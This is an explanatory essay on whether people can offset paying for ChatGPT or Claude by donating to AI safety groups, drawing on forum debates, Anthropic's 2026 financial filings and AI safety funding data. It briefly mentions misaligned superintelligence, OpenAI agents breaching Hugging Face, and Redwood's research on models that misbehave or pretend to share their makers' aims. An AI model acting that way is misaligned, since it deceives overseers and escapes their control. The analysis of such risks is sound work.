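# Offsetting AI Subscription Spending with Donations to AI Safety Work

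## The proposal and where it came from

Some people who pay for AI models think their money hastens a dangerous technology, and they donate to AI safety work to make up for it. The usual example is a person who pays $20 a month for a basic paid ChatGPT or Claude plan because it helps with their research or code. They also believe the company selling it is rushing towards systems that nobody knows how to control, so they send money, often the same amount, to an organisation that works on making AI safe. That donation is an offset, a good act done to cancel the harm or the wrongness of another act by the same person.

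These companies are the frontier labs, the few firms that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A lab trains a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of computer chips, then sells access to individuals by monthly subscription and to businesses mostly by usage. Labs have to pay for training before the model earns anything, so they need investors as well as customers, and investors look at what customers already pay.

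Many researchers, including some at AI labs, fear that an AI much more capable than people could pursue aims its makers never intended, and that people would be unable to stop it. They call such a system misaligned, and they call the work of preventing misalignment "alignment". In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, quotes the Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and adds that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

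In *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, Dickens (2025) gives the plainest version of the argument that a $20 subscription to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, does harm. A lab spends some of its revenue on more powerful systems and eventually builds a superintelligence, which has a good chance of being misaligned and killing everyone. The subscription makes that happen slightly sooner, which leaves less time for alignment research and regulation. This effect is called acceleration. Competition makes it worse, on this view, because when one lab can afford a bigger model its rivals have to find the money for one too, and a lab that stops to test its systems risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

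AI safety nonprofits try to reduce the danger in quite different ways. Some do technical research. Transluce evaluates AI systems and investigates incidents involving them, and it asks for donations so that it can stay independent. FAR.AI, another research group, makes a similar appeal in *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone*. Other nonprofits study regulation or campaign for governments to slow the labs down. Much of the money comes from large philanthropic funders. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Someone who gives $240 a year to a group like this is a very small donor by comparison.

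### Carbon and meat

People were paying to offset their own harms long before AI subscriptions existed, most familiarly through carbon offsets. Someone whose flight emits a tonne of carbon dioxide pays for a project elsewhere that removes a tonne or prevents one from being emitted, such as planting trees, burying charcoal, or replacing a coal plant with a wind farm. An auditor checks the project, a registry issues a credit for each tonne, and the buyer retires the credit so that nobody else can use it. Offsetting can work because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so the climate responds to the total, wherever each tonne enters or leaves. The saving must also be additional, meaning that it would not have occurred without the decision to offset. Paying a landowner to preserve a forest they never meant to cut down saves no carbon, and many carbon projects have failed on this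 point.

One company has proposed carbon offsets for AI use. According to the discussion thread *Company wants to do the carbon footprint offset thing*, someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude daily would pay about $30 a year to offset 18 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Roughly half the money would buy permanent carbon removal, and the rest would go to watershed and power-grid projects, auditing and research. The purchase would address the electricity and water used to produce the answers, but not AI acceleration, which is what worries the people in this debate.

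Meat offsets apply the idea of carbon offsets to animals. A person who objects to how farms keep chickens continues to eat them, but donates to a group that campaigns against factory farming, perhaps by pressing supermarkets to stop selling eggs from caged hens. The donation is the estimated number of animals that a year of the diet harms, divided by the estimated number that the group spares per dollar. In a hypothetical case where the diet harms 25 birds and the group spares one bird per dollar, a $25 donation would offset the harm. But chickens are much less obviously interchangeable than tonnes of carbon dioxide, since the birds that the campaign helps are not the ones the donor eats, which don't benefit. The donor could also give up chicken and still donate the $25.

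### Ladish's $480

Followers of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good, had argued about meat offsets for years. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on reducing the risks from AI, applied the idea to a chatbot. On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he announced in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (Ladish, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he had decided to give $240 each to two organisations. The total matched the $480 he expected to pay OpenAI for two years of ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month.

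He had reasons to pay for AI tools as well as to donate. After a few months with ChatGPT and Claude, he had found them extremely useful for research and also useful for understanding AI. He thought it would be "quite bad for the world" if conscientious people who worried about AI stopped using such tools, since they would fall behind everyone else, including in alignment and policy work. But he also thought that OpenAI, and other labs to varying degrees, were reckless because they were scaling up and deploying systems without understanding them well enough to be confident they were safe. His $20 a month was little to a company spending hundreds of millions on training, but it was still a contribution, and he wanted to recognise that.

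He gave a few modest arguments for the donation itself. He thought offsetting was much better than adding to a shared problem and doing nothing about it, which is what people usually do. He also valued working out an offset because it forces people to keep track of how their actions affect others. He wrote that a lot of harm comes from people losing track of this.

Ladish raised the standard objection himself. Someone who judges acts by their results should spend the money they set aside for doing good where it does the most good. If paying OpenAI makes them feel they owe the world more, they can donate more, but they have no reason to give the extra to AI safety in particular. He called this "a decently good point" but went ahead anyway, mainly because he thought a public and costly commitment could help people coordinate. He considered direct work on alignment, or on policy that buys time,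 much more important than any offset, and said he would not think less of people who paid for AI on a small scale and donated nothing.

He admitted that he had spent little time choosing the recipients. He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a solid record of drawing attention to the danger of extinction from AI and urging labs to act less recklessly. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was working on regulation that might give researchers more time. MIRI staff had told him that money was not their main constraint, though they could use more, and he guessed that the same was true of GovAI. But Ben Garfinkel of GovAI replied the next day that a lack of money would probably keep it from hiring and expanding as it wished, and that it had not yet secured enough even to stay at its current size for the next couple of years.

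Ladish also posted *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* on LessWrong, a forum for the readers he most wanted to reach, people concerned about AI. When asked why he chose to donate a dollar for each dollar spent, he said he had no principled reason. He called the ratio a decent Schelling point, a choice people can settle on without consulting each other because it stands out, and he doubted that rough calculations of the harm would help much.

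### What happened to the idea

The suggestion came up again in May 2024, after several safety-minded staff had left OpenAI and the company had dissolved its team for aligning superintelligence. In *Cancelling GPT subscription*, forum user adekcz (2024) wrote that OpenAI had crossed a line and that others should stop paying too. One commenter proposed instead that people who fund OpenAI by using ChatGPT should also fund promising safety efforts, and that somebody knowledgeable should recommend a fund. adekcz disliked how close this came to moral offsetting, and compared it to an animal activist eating factory-farmed meat because it saves time for helping animals. adekcz allowed that the arithmetic might work, but thought a slightly broader view of ethics would discourage such reasoning. adekcz subscribed to Claude, believing that Anthropic deserved more trust.

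Michael Dickens returned to the question in October 2025 and tried to calculate the right amount. His estimate was close enough to one dollar donated per dollar spent that he rounded it to that. He had given a good deal to AI safety the year before, none of it as an offset, and now thought he would add $240 a year to match his spending on Claude. He was still undecided about whether moral offsetting makes sense, but figured he "might as well do it".

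Other proposals would redirect the subscription payment itself. On the same forum, Watts wished that a safety organisation would run a freely available model and charge for access, so that his subscription would support work he approved of. Someone replied that AI companies could offer a checkbox that sends a customer's fees only to safety research. Watts loved the idea but guessed that perhaps 100 people would care about it. A similar suggestion on LessWrong, that lab employees pledge part of their pay to safety causes, met considerable resistance, with one person answering that "There is no offsetting creating a world ender."

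The practice has stayed very small. Ladish and Dickens seem to be the only people who have publicly stated a figure for offsetting an AI subscription under their own names, and as of December 2026 there is no sign of a fund or pledge for subscribers. Some private donors surely offset their subscriptions without announcing it. A shortage of places to donate can't explain the low uptake, since Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, compiled a list of campaigning groups in November and argued that they could put more money to use within weeks.

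People with doubts about paying have mostly dealt with them in other ways. A software engineer who pays Anthropic $20 a month on and off writes in the newsletter *I Will No Doubt Get Lots Of Productive Work Done* (2026) about worrying more over the environment and other social costs than over extinction. The engineer concluded that one person's share of the harm is tiny, that the tool is useful enough to outweigh it, and that it is better to buy from whichever company seems most thoughtful. Marcus wants the public to boycott generative AI altogether.

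### Three claims in one donation

This kind of offset works only if the payment does harm, a donation can undo that much harm, and undoing it makes the payment acceptable. Ladish's readers started arguing about the harm within a day.

A commenter called TheoC thought that paying for ChatGPT was likely to be very harmful in expectation unless the subscriber used it directly for alignment work. The AI researcher Neel Nanda found this unreasonably strong, given how many other people use these products. TheoC answered that a tiny share of an enormous catastrophe is still a lot. Nanda agreed in principle, but pointed out that the good a person can do grows by the same factor. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than previously thought, then Ladish's job of preventing one is a thousand times more valuable, and the subscription is still trivial beside it. This is a good reply to anyone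 who agonises over $20, though it shows only that they have better things to think about, and the payment could still be harmful. A LessWrong reader questioned whether the payment does harm at all, suggesting that steady income from customers might make OpenAI less reckless by making it less dependent on impatient investors.

Even if an AI subscription does harm, it doesn't follow that a donation can reverse it, and TheoC thought that donating a dollar for each dollar spent certainly would not. TheoC argued that alignment research lacked ideas, talent and infrastructure more than money, so an extra dollar sped up the labs more than it helped the people trying to make AI safe. A larger donation would solve this if safety work simply gets less out of each dollar, but no donation would be large enough if the field can't turn more money into more safety at all. Carbon offsets can be measured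 in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for the risk that a subscription adds or a donation removes.

Another question, and the one behind adekcz's discomfort, is whether a donation makes the subscription permissible. A person can accept that the donation fully offsets the subscription and still think it wrong to pay for something they believe is dangerous. Ladish's own position is slightly odd here, because he advised worried people to keep paying for the tools whether or not they offset, so he considered the subscription acceptable even without a donation. He hoped the $480 would do some good and help him be honest about his part in the problem. Someone who thinks the subscription would be wrong without the donation also needs the donation to make it permissible, which is a much greater demand.

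## The harm to be offset: what a subscription payment adds to AI development

People who offset a subscription believe that dangerous AI will arrive sooner because they paid. That is true only if the lab does something with the money that it would not have done otherwise. Outsiders long had to guess how labs spent their income, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator on 26 October and added its results for July to September on 2 November.

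### Where the $20 goes

In those three months Anthropic took in $17 billion and spent $17.5 billion running the business, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The largest expense was computing power, or compute. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts it at 58% of revenue, or $11.60 of every $20 that customers paid. Anthropic uses compute to develop new models as well as to answer customers, so only part of the $11.60 is the cost of serving the subscriber. All other costs came to about $9, which left the company 67 cents short on each $20. Excluding staff pay in shares and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, it made about $3 on each $20.

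Customers used to cover much less of Anthropic's compute costs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus, calculates that the company spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the spring of 2026. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but according to leaked results summarised by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025. That is about $52 in costs for every $20 of revenue, and investors made up most of the difference.

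These are averages, but an offsetter needs to know the marginal effect of one more subscriber, which depends a lot on whether the lab has spare compute. Some of Anthropic's long-term contracts oblige it to pay for compute even when it doesn't use it, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If that compute is idle, another subscriber costs almost nothing to serve, and nearly all of the $20 is extra money for the lab.

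Anthropic usually books hardware 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), but in the third quarter demand exceeded its plans and it had to spend $5 billion on compute at short notice, at higher prices. A subscriber who joined that summer on the $20 plan and had Claude write code all day could easily have cost Anthropic more than they paid.

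Anthropic seems to have noticed such customers. *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that in April some people on the $20 plan found that it no longer included Claude Code, the company's popular programming tool. Anthropic called this a test on a small share of users. It was also pushing business clients towards paying for what they used. Both moves make sense if flat fees lose money on heavy users. In that case, a subscriber who thinks Anthropic is dangerous might conclude that the best protest is to keep the $20 plan and use it as heavily as possible, because this would cost the company money.

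That would work better if the supply of chips were fixed, because a new subscriber would then take capacity from somebody else. Revenue would hardly change if another customer hit a usage limit and bought less as a result, and research would slow down if the capacity came from Anthropic's researchers. Chips are hard to get, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the compute market is "intensely competitive". But Anthropic did secure more computing capacity over the summer, at a high price, and strong demand also encourages it to order more for later. Deutscher puts its purchase commitments at $55 billion at the end of 2025 and roughly $314 billion by the third quarter. A heavy user may cost Anthropic a little money this year but help justify a data centre that opens in 2028, where Anthropic can also train models.

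### What a subscriber is worth to investors

Investors still supply much more money than customers do. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and raised $110.8 billion in financing, as Parekh notes. Customers help it raise that money, because investors look closely at sales growth. When Anthropic raised $65 billion of that total in May, it announced that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached $47 billion. It said in a statement quoted by The Inquirer (2026) that the new money would help it serve "historic demand" and stay at the front of research. OpenAI's sales grew by only 18% from one quarter to the next, which unnerved investors, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Even a subscriber who costs more than $20 a month to serve adds to the sales that investors want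 to see grow.

A crude calculation gives some idea of the size of this effect. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, expected the share sale to raise about $100 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, so the sale would raise about $1.50 for each dollar of annual revenue. If the amount raised moved in proportion to revenue, a person paying $240 a year would bring in about $350 more from investors. The true figure is probably lower, because subscriptions accounted for only 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and investors may care more about the 11,900 businesses that each pay it over $100,000 a year.

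Cancelling doesn't entirely end a user's contribution either. TheoC, commenting on Ladish's post, argued that people who use ChatGPT without paying still give OpenAI training data and encourage investment. On that view, someone who switches from the paid plan to the free one still helps the lab, even though it loses their $20 a month.

Anthropic also may not need the money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so another $240 might sit in the bank for years. However, Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year and about half of the total due by 2030. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, observes that customers, by contrast, can leave whenever they like.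 Anthropic can fund this year's research without any particular subscriber, but it could hardly have committed to so much spending over the next decade without expecting millions of subscribers.

### How much speed money buys

More money for a lab does not necessarily mean faster progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that recent growth in what models can do has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same amount of computing. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated the compute involved.

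Although money can't simply buy good ideas, subscription revenue can speed up progress without ever paying for a larger training run. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments use chips. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The link between revenue and progress could soon become closer. Deutscher reports that Anthropic expects its models to become capable of "dramatically" accelerating AI development, and a lab whose models do the research can add researchers by renting more machines.

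A recent delay at Anthropic gives some sense of scale. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, which did not bind its rivals. If holding back a leading lab's main training run for six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, one customer's $240 cannot change the date by much.

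### Nine hundredths of a second

The effect of one subscriber might be small, though people still argue about it. As a toy example, suppose that 1% more revenue over a year would bring dangerous AI forward by three days. Nobody has measured this, but if a lab's progress rose in proportion to its revenue, earning 1% more would let it finish a year's work about 3.6 days early.

A subscriber's $240 is about 3.5 billionths of $68 billion, or 0.35 millionths of that 1%. Multiplying three days by 0.35 millionths gives about 0.09 seconds. If the dangerous AI then killed everyone, each of 8 billion people would lose 0.09 seconds of life, or about 23 person-years in total.

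The three-day estimate is probably too high. The AI Futures Project estimated about the same effect for a six-week halt to a major training run, which sounds much more disruptive than losing 1% of sales. If the effect were a tenth of what was assumed, the subscriber would cause a loss of 2.3 person-years. If the AI also had only a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss would fall to about three person-months.

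On the other hand, the example counts only the time people lose because the catastrophe comes sooner. Acceleration also leaves less time to prevent it. Suppose, again for illustration, that one more year of preparation would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Losing 0.09 seconds of preparation would then raise that chance by about 3 in 100 billion, which across 8 billion people is nearly a quarter of a death. The harm depends mostly on numbers that nobody knows, and could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 23 person-years.

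Neel Nanda, who called Ladish's effect negligible, imagined dividing responsibility for ChatGPT's whole impact among several million users, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. The toy example supports his claim that one user's share is tiny beside the good Ladish did in his job, since a year of safety work that delayed the danger by one minute would outweigh about 650 subscriptions. For people who don't work on AI risk, Nanda guessed that donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds such work, would also matter far more than what they paid for ChatGPT.

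But 23 person-years is a lot of life to lose in exchange for using a chatbot. A driver whose carelessness took 23 years off a stranger's life could not excuse it by pointing out how many people the local hospital had saved. TheoC's point about tiny shares of an enormous harm therefore still holds despite the comparison with Ladish's job. Nanda also thought that keeping track of minor harms causes more stress than it is worth. He suspected that many people do it because they want to be good, and calculate the consequences afterwards.

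TheoC replied that the same reasoning would excuse flying and eating meat. Nanda agreed, and said that fewer effective altruists should be vegan, judged by their own aims. TheoC also argued that people who refuse to pay help to set a norm, so they influence more than their own $240. Nanda granted the point in principle but doubted that the average refuser would win over more than about five others. He also warned against crediting one person with everyone their converts later persuaded. Five converts would raise the toy figure to a little over half a second.

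He also doubted that even a mass boycott would determine whether AI products made money. Anthropic's accounts partly support this view, since customers who pay by usage provide 79% of its revenue. Yet under the toy assumption, losing every Claude subscriber would delay the danger by about two months, far longer than Anthropic's own training delay did.

### When no single payment matters

A $20-a-month subscription may add to AI development on average, even though Anthropic won't cancel an order for chips because one person stopped paying. Shoppers often say that their meat purchases make no difference, and the usual reply is that a supermarket may order chickens in crates of 100. Out of every 100 purchases, 99 change nothing and one prompts the manager to order another crate. The shopper can't tell which purchase that will be, so on average each chicken bought leads the manager to order one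 more.

A lab's spending could work in a similar way. Suppose Anthropic expands its computing in steps of $100 million as revenue grows. An extra $240 then has about a 1 in 417,000 chance of triggering the next step, so the expected increase in spending is still $240. The 0.09 seconds in the toy example is likewise an average across subscribers, most of whom would not bring danger forward at all, while a very few would bring it forward by hours.

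This reply assumes that the manager adjusts the order when sales change. A supermarket that orders too many chickens every week and throws away the surplus can lose several customers without ordering fewer, and Anthropic has an enormous surplus of cash. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth in the third quarter, according to Nolan. Ten million people on the $20 plan pay that much in three months, and Anthropic still added to its commitments. A few dollars more or less probably change its plans much less than the simple average implies.

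Subscription payments probably still affect AI development a little. Anthropic needs $70 billion to meet its commitments over the next year and hundreds of billions after that, so a lasting fall in sales would eventually reduce what it could build. Investors may also react to slow growth long before the cash runs out, as OpenAI found in August.

### Could paying make things safer?

Subscription payments might even reduce the danger. A LessWrong reader commenting on Ladish's post suggested that steady income could free OpenAI from impatient investors. The reader admitted that subscription income probably couldn't compete with venture funding, but thought any effect it had was more likely to be good than bad.

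Evidence from the past year counts against this idea. Anthropic's business generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and the company raised 28 times as much from investors over the same period, so its success with customers has attracted outside money instead of replacing it. Anthropic is also still trying to build better models. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Having plenty of cash does make it easier for a lab to wait, and Anthropic had plenty when it postponed its training run. But most of that cash came from investors, so subscribers deserve little credit for the delay.

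Paying may also do good if the money goes to a more careful company, which is roughly why adekcz chose Claude over ChatGPT. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board.

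Mowshowitz wasn't reassured. He thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also predicted that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Amodei announced the training delay a month later, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction because the delay gained just 2 to 3 days.

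Even if Anthropic is the safer lab, the effect of a subscription depends on what the customer would have done otherwise. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude moves $240 a year from one lab to the other and leaves the industry's total income about the same, which could do some good if Anthropic is more careful. A first-time subscriber who would otherwise have paid no lab adds to that total and also puts pressure on Anthropic's competitors. By August Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than 50% above OpenAI's, and Parekh expects OpenAI to respond on price. To justify the subscription on safety grounds, a first-time subscriber has to believe that a richer Anthropic makes the other labs more careful, and that this matters more than faster AI development.

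## What a donation to AI safety takes away

To cancel the harm of a $240 subscription, a donation has to remove at least as much danger as the subscription added. The donor has to give money that they would not have given anyway, and the recipient has to use it for work that nobody else would have funded. That work must make a catastrophe less likely, or delay it, and must do so before the dangerous AI arrives. A gift that completely fails any one of these conditions offsets nothing.

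Donors can check the first condition themselves. Someone who already gives $2,000 a year to AI safety and starts calling $240 of it an offset has changed nothing. If they take the $240 from a malaria charity instead, the danger from AI may fall, but people who would have slept under that charity's nets will go without them. Dickens planned to add $240 to what he already gave, which meets the condition as long as he doesn't give $240 less to the next appeal.

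The rest depends on what other people do. Nobody has measured how often AI safety donations succeed, but researchers have measured how often carbon offsets do, which are subject to much the same conditions.

### How carbon credits turned out

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 studies, found by searching about 65,000 papers, that compared carbon projects with a credible alternative, such as a similar forest whose owner sold no credits. The studies cover 2,346 projects and 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. The emission cuts they found were less than 16% of what the projects' developers had claimed, so about 812 million of the credits probably represented no real reduction.

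Projects that destroyed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that some chemical factories produce as waste, did best, achieving 68% of the emission reductions they claimed. Projects to prevent deforestation achieved 25%, and efficient cookstove projects achieved 11%. The studies found no statistically significant reduction from Chinese wind farms or American forest management.

The wind farms that received credit money were no less profitable than those built without it, so developers would probably have built them anyway. American landowners who enrolled their forests had already been logging less than their neighbours for decades, and they earned credits for continuing to do so. The stoves failed for a different reason. In one Indian trial, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random, and found no significant fall in firewood use. Two in five of the households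 given stoves also kept using their old one, and some may have cooked bigger meals.

A year later, Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) concluded in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* that the most widely used programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more. They relied partly on Probst and colleagues, so their conclusion is not fully independent confirmation. They blame incentives, since developers choose and pay their own auditors and many buyers want cheap credits more than good ones. They also describe leakage, in which a timber company that can't log one forest logs another. Estimates of leakage through the timber market are typically above 70%. They think a few kinds of project can work, including capturing gas from landfills.

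An AI safety donor can't look up a figure like 16%. Researchers can compare protected forests with unprotected ones because there are many forests and satellites can photograph them all. Even so, when two teams studied the same 26 forest projects, one put the achievement at 10.5% and the other at 18.5%. If dangerous AI arrives, it will arrive only once, and nobody can rerun the years before it without a particular nonprofit to see whether the outcome changes.

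Donors therefore count things like papers, new laws or grants instead, and even grants are hard to count. *Announcing Trace* introduced a public database of AI safety funding in August 2026, with rough guesses where funders publish no figures. By November the database held more than 4,900 grants, but it itemised only 9% of the $47 million it attributes to one fund. Even a complete list would record only what funders paid for, not how much safer the work made anyone.

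### Is the field short of money?

In March 2023 Ladish received two answers to this question that seemed to conflict. Garfinkel said that GovAI needed money, while TheoC said that alignment needed ideas and talent more. Both could have been right, since TheoC was describing a whole research field and Garfinkel was describing one policy group that wanted to hire. Garfinkel also thought that the money GovAI needed to stay at its current size would "probably come together soon". If so, Ladish's $240 did little to keep GovAI going, though it may have paid for a small part of its expansion.

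The field has far more money now. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders. By its figures, they gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses. The totals also exclude the labs' own spending on safety. The table shows the largest funders and two that are open to small donors.

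| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Donors it is looking for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Over $250,000 a year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | None |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Over $100,000 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | None |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | "Qualifying donors" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | No stated policy |
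| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Around $50,000 or more |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | No formal route |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Anyone |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Anyone |

More than half of the 2026 total comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

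The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to assess. In March it pledged to grant $1 billion within a year, but *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) lists health research, jobs and children's mental health among the purposes. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models as well as defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. It had not published a list of these grants by November.

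Anthropic's founders and staff could eventually give much more. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that they and the OpenAI Foundation together have about $370 billion for philanthropy, according to the technology site TNW. Giving away a tenth of that each year would release $37 billion, though much of it would go to causes other than AI. When asked how much his organisation might receive, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said "we have basically no idea" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). *we need unhobbled donors* (2026), a post by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, predicts a slow start because staff usually have to wait months after a company goes public before they can sell their shares.

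ChatGPT subscribers already fund a little safety work, because each subscription makes OpenAI slightly more valuable and the OpenAI Foundation slightly richer. TNW considers this a problem because the money for independent scrutiny of the labs increasingly depends on how highly investors value them.

TheoC's objection is still fairly strong. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main constraint is its own lack of staff. However, organisations can also use money to recruit people. Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries, and BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, has given 95 people about $59,000 each to move into AI safety or biosecurity. Coefficient also thinks money given now is worth more than money given in two years, because organisations need time to hire.

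### What happens to another $240

Redwood Research already had a $36 million grant when Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million for it over the next two years. If a subscriber gives Redwood $240 and Coefficient covers whatever Redwood can't raise elsewhere, Coefficient can give $240 less, and the subscriber has in effect donated to Coefficient. Coefficient might then give the $240 to another AI safety group, which would preserve the offset, or spend it on farm animals or global health, which it also funds. If Coefficient lacks the staff to find another good grant, the money may go unspent.

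Coefficient probably doesn't adjust an eight-figure grant for a gift of this size. In that case Redwood has $240 more, which it could spend on a little more computing. But many small gifts together could lead a large funder to give less, so on average a donor should expect to lose some of the gift's effect.

The same doubt applies to FAR.AI, the research group that appeals to small donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient and several other institutions as backers in 2025. On its donation page, *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone*, FAR.AI tells donors that even a small gift "sends a powerful signal to our partners" that people care. It also offers to discuss what a donation would achieve that might not happen otherwise. This is worth asking about for any offsetter, though a $240 gift may be too small to warrant much discussion.

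Small donors are more likely to add something where large donors can't or won't give. American law limits how much charities that receive tax-deductible donations can spend on lobbying. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction and many foundations avoid funding it. According to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) working on AI safety spent $310,000.

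The law also caps what each person can give to a political campaign, at $7,000 according to *we need unhobbled donors*, so a campaign needs many donors. Dickens writes in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told him its political action committee, which supports candidates, also depends on small donors. Subscribers who are not US citizens or permanent residents may not give to such a committee. The Secure AI Project, another policy group, has been seeking individual donations of any size to show that it has broad support.

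New projects can be short of money too. This year a fund called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. This is better evidence of a shortage than a charity's own appeal. Some of the other 58 may have found support elsewhere, though, because Lightcone Commons imported applications from the fund and expected to grant about $45 million in its first round.

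Early gifts can occasionally matter a great deal. In an appeal for donors, Manifund (2026) cites the $143,000 that four people directed through its platform to start Timaeus, a research group, in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation to which Coefficient has given $160 million. Manifund picked this example because it went well, and a fair test would also count the projects that failed.

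The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match gifts to MIRI in 2025, up to $1.3 million. A match like this doubles a donor's effect only if the fund would otherwise have kept the money or spent it on something less useful.

### Research, policy or a pause

Even if a donation pays for work that nobody else would have funded, the work may not reduce the danger. Redwood, for example, studies how to use AI models safely even if they try to misbehave, and how models can pretend to share their makers' aims. This research could prevent a catastrophe if the methods work on far more capable systems and the labs adopt them, but a lab in a race may skip any safeguard that slows it down. Dickens doubts that alignment researchers will work out how to prevent extinction.

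Technical research can also make AI models better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, began partly as alignment research. OpenAI used it to help turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, which attracted the customers and investors that an offsetter worries about. Such research can still be good, because labs are more likely to adopt a safeguard that improves their product, but a donor can't assume that it slows AI development. Some of the donation may also go to the labs. Coefficient wants its research groups to have larger computing budgets, and the data company Mercor's new safety fund covers the fees researchers pay to use AI models.

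Policy groups try to change what the labs are allowed to do. Dickens thinks some modest rules are worth having, such as protecting whistleblowers, who expose dangerous behaviour, and tracking large computing facilities, which would make it easier to shut systems down later. He also thinks that nobody knows how to write a regulation that would prevent extinction, and that most policy research groups spend too much time on questions that are easier to study but less important. Policy work can also backfire. He worries that the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress for safety rules, encourages an arms race by warning that a rival nation might build advanced AI first.

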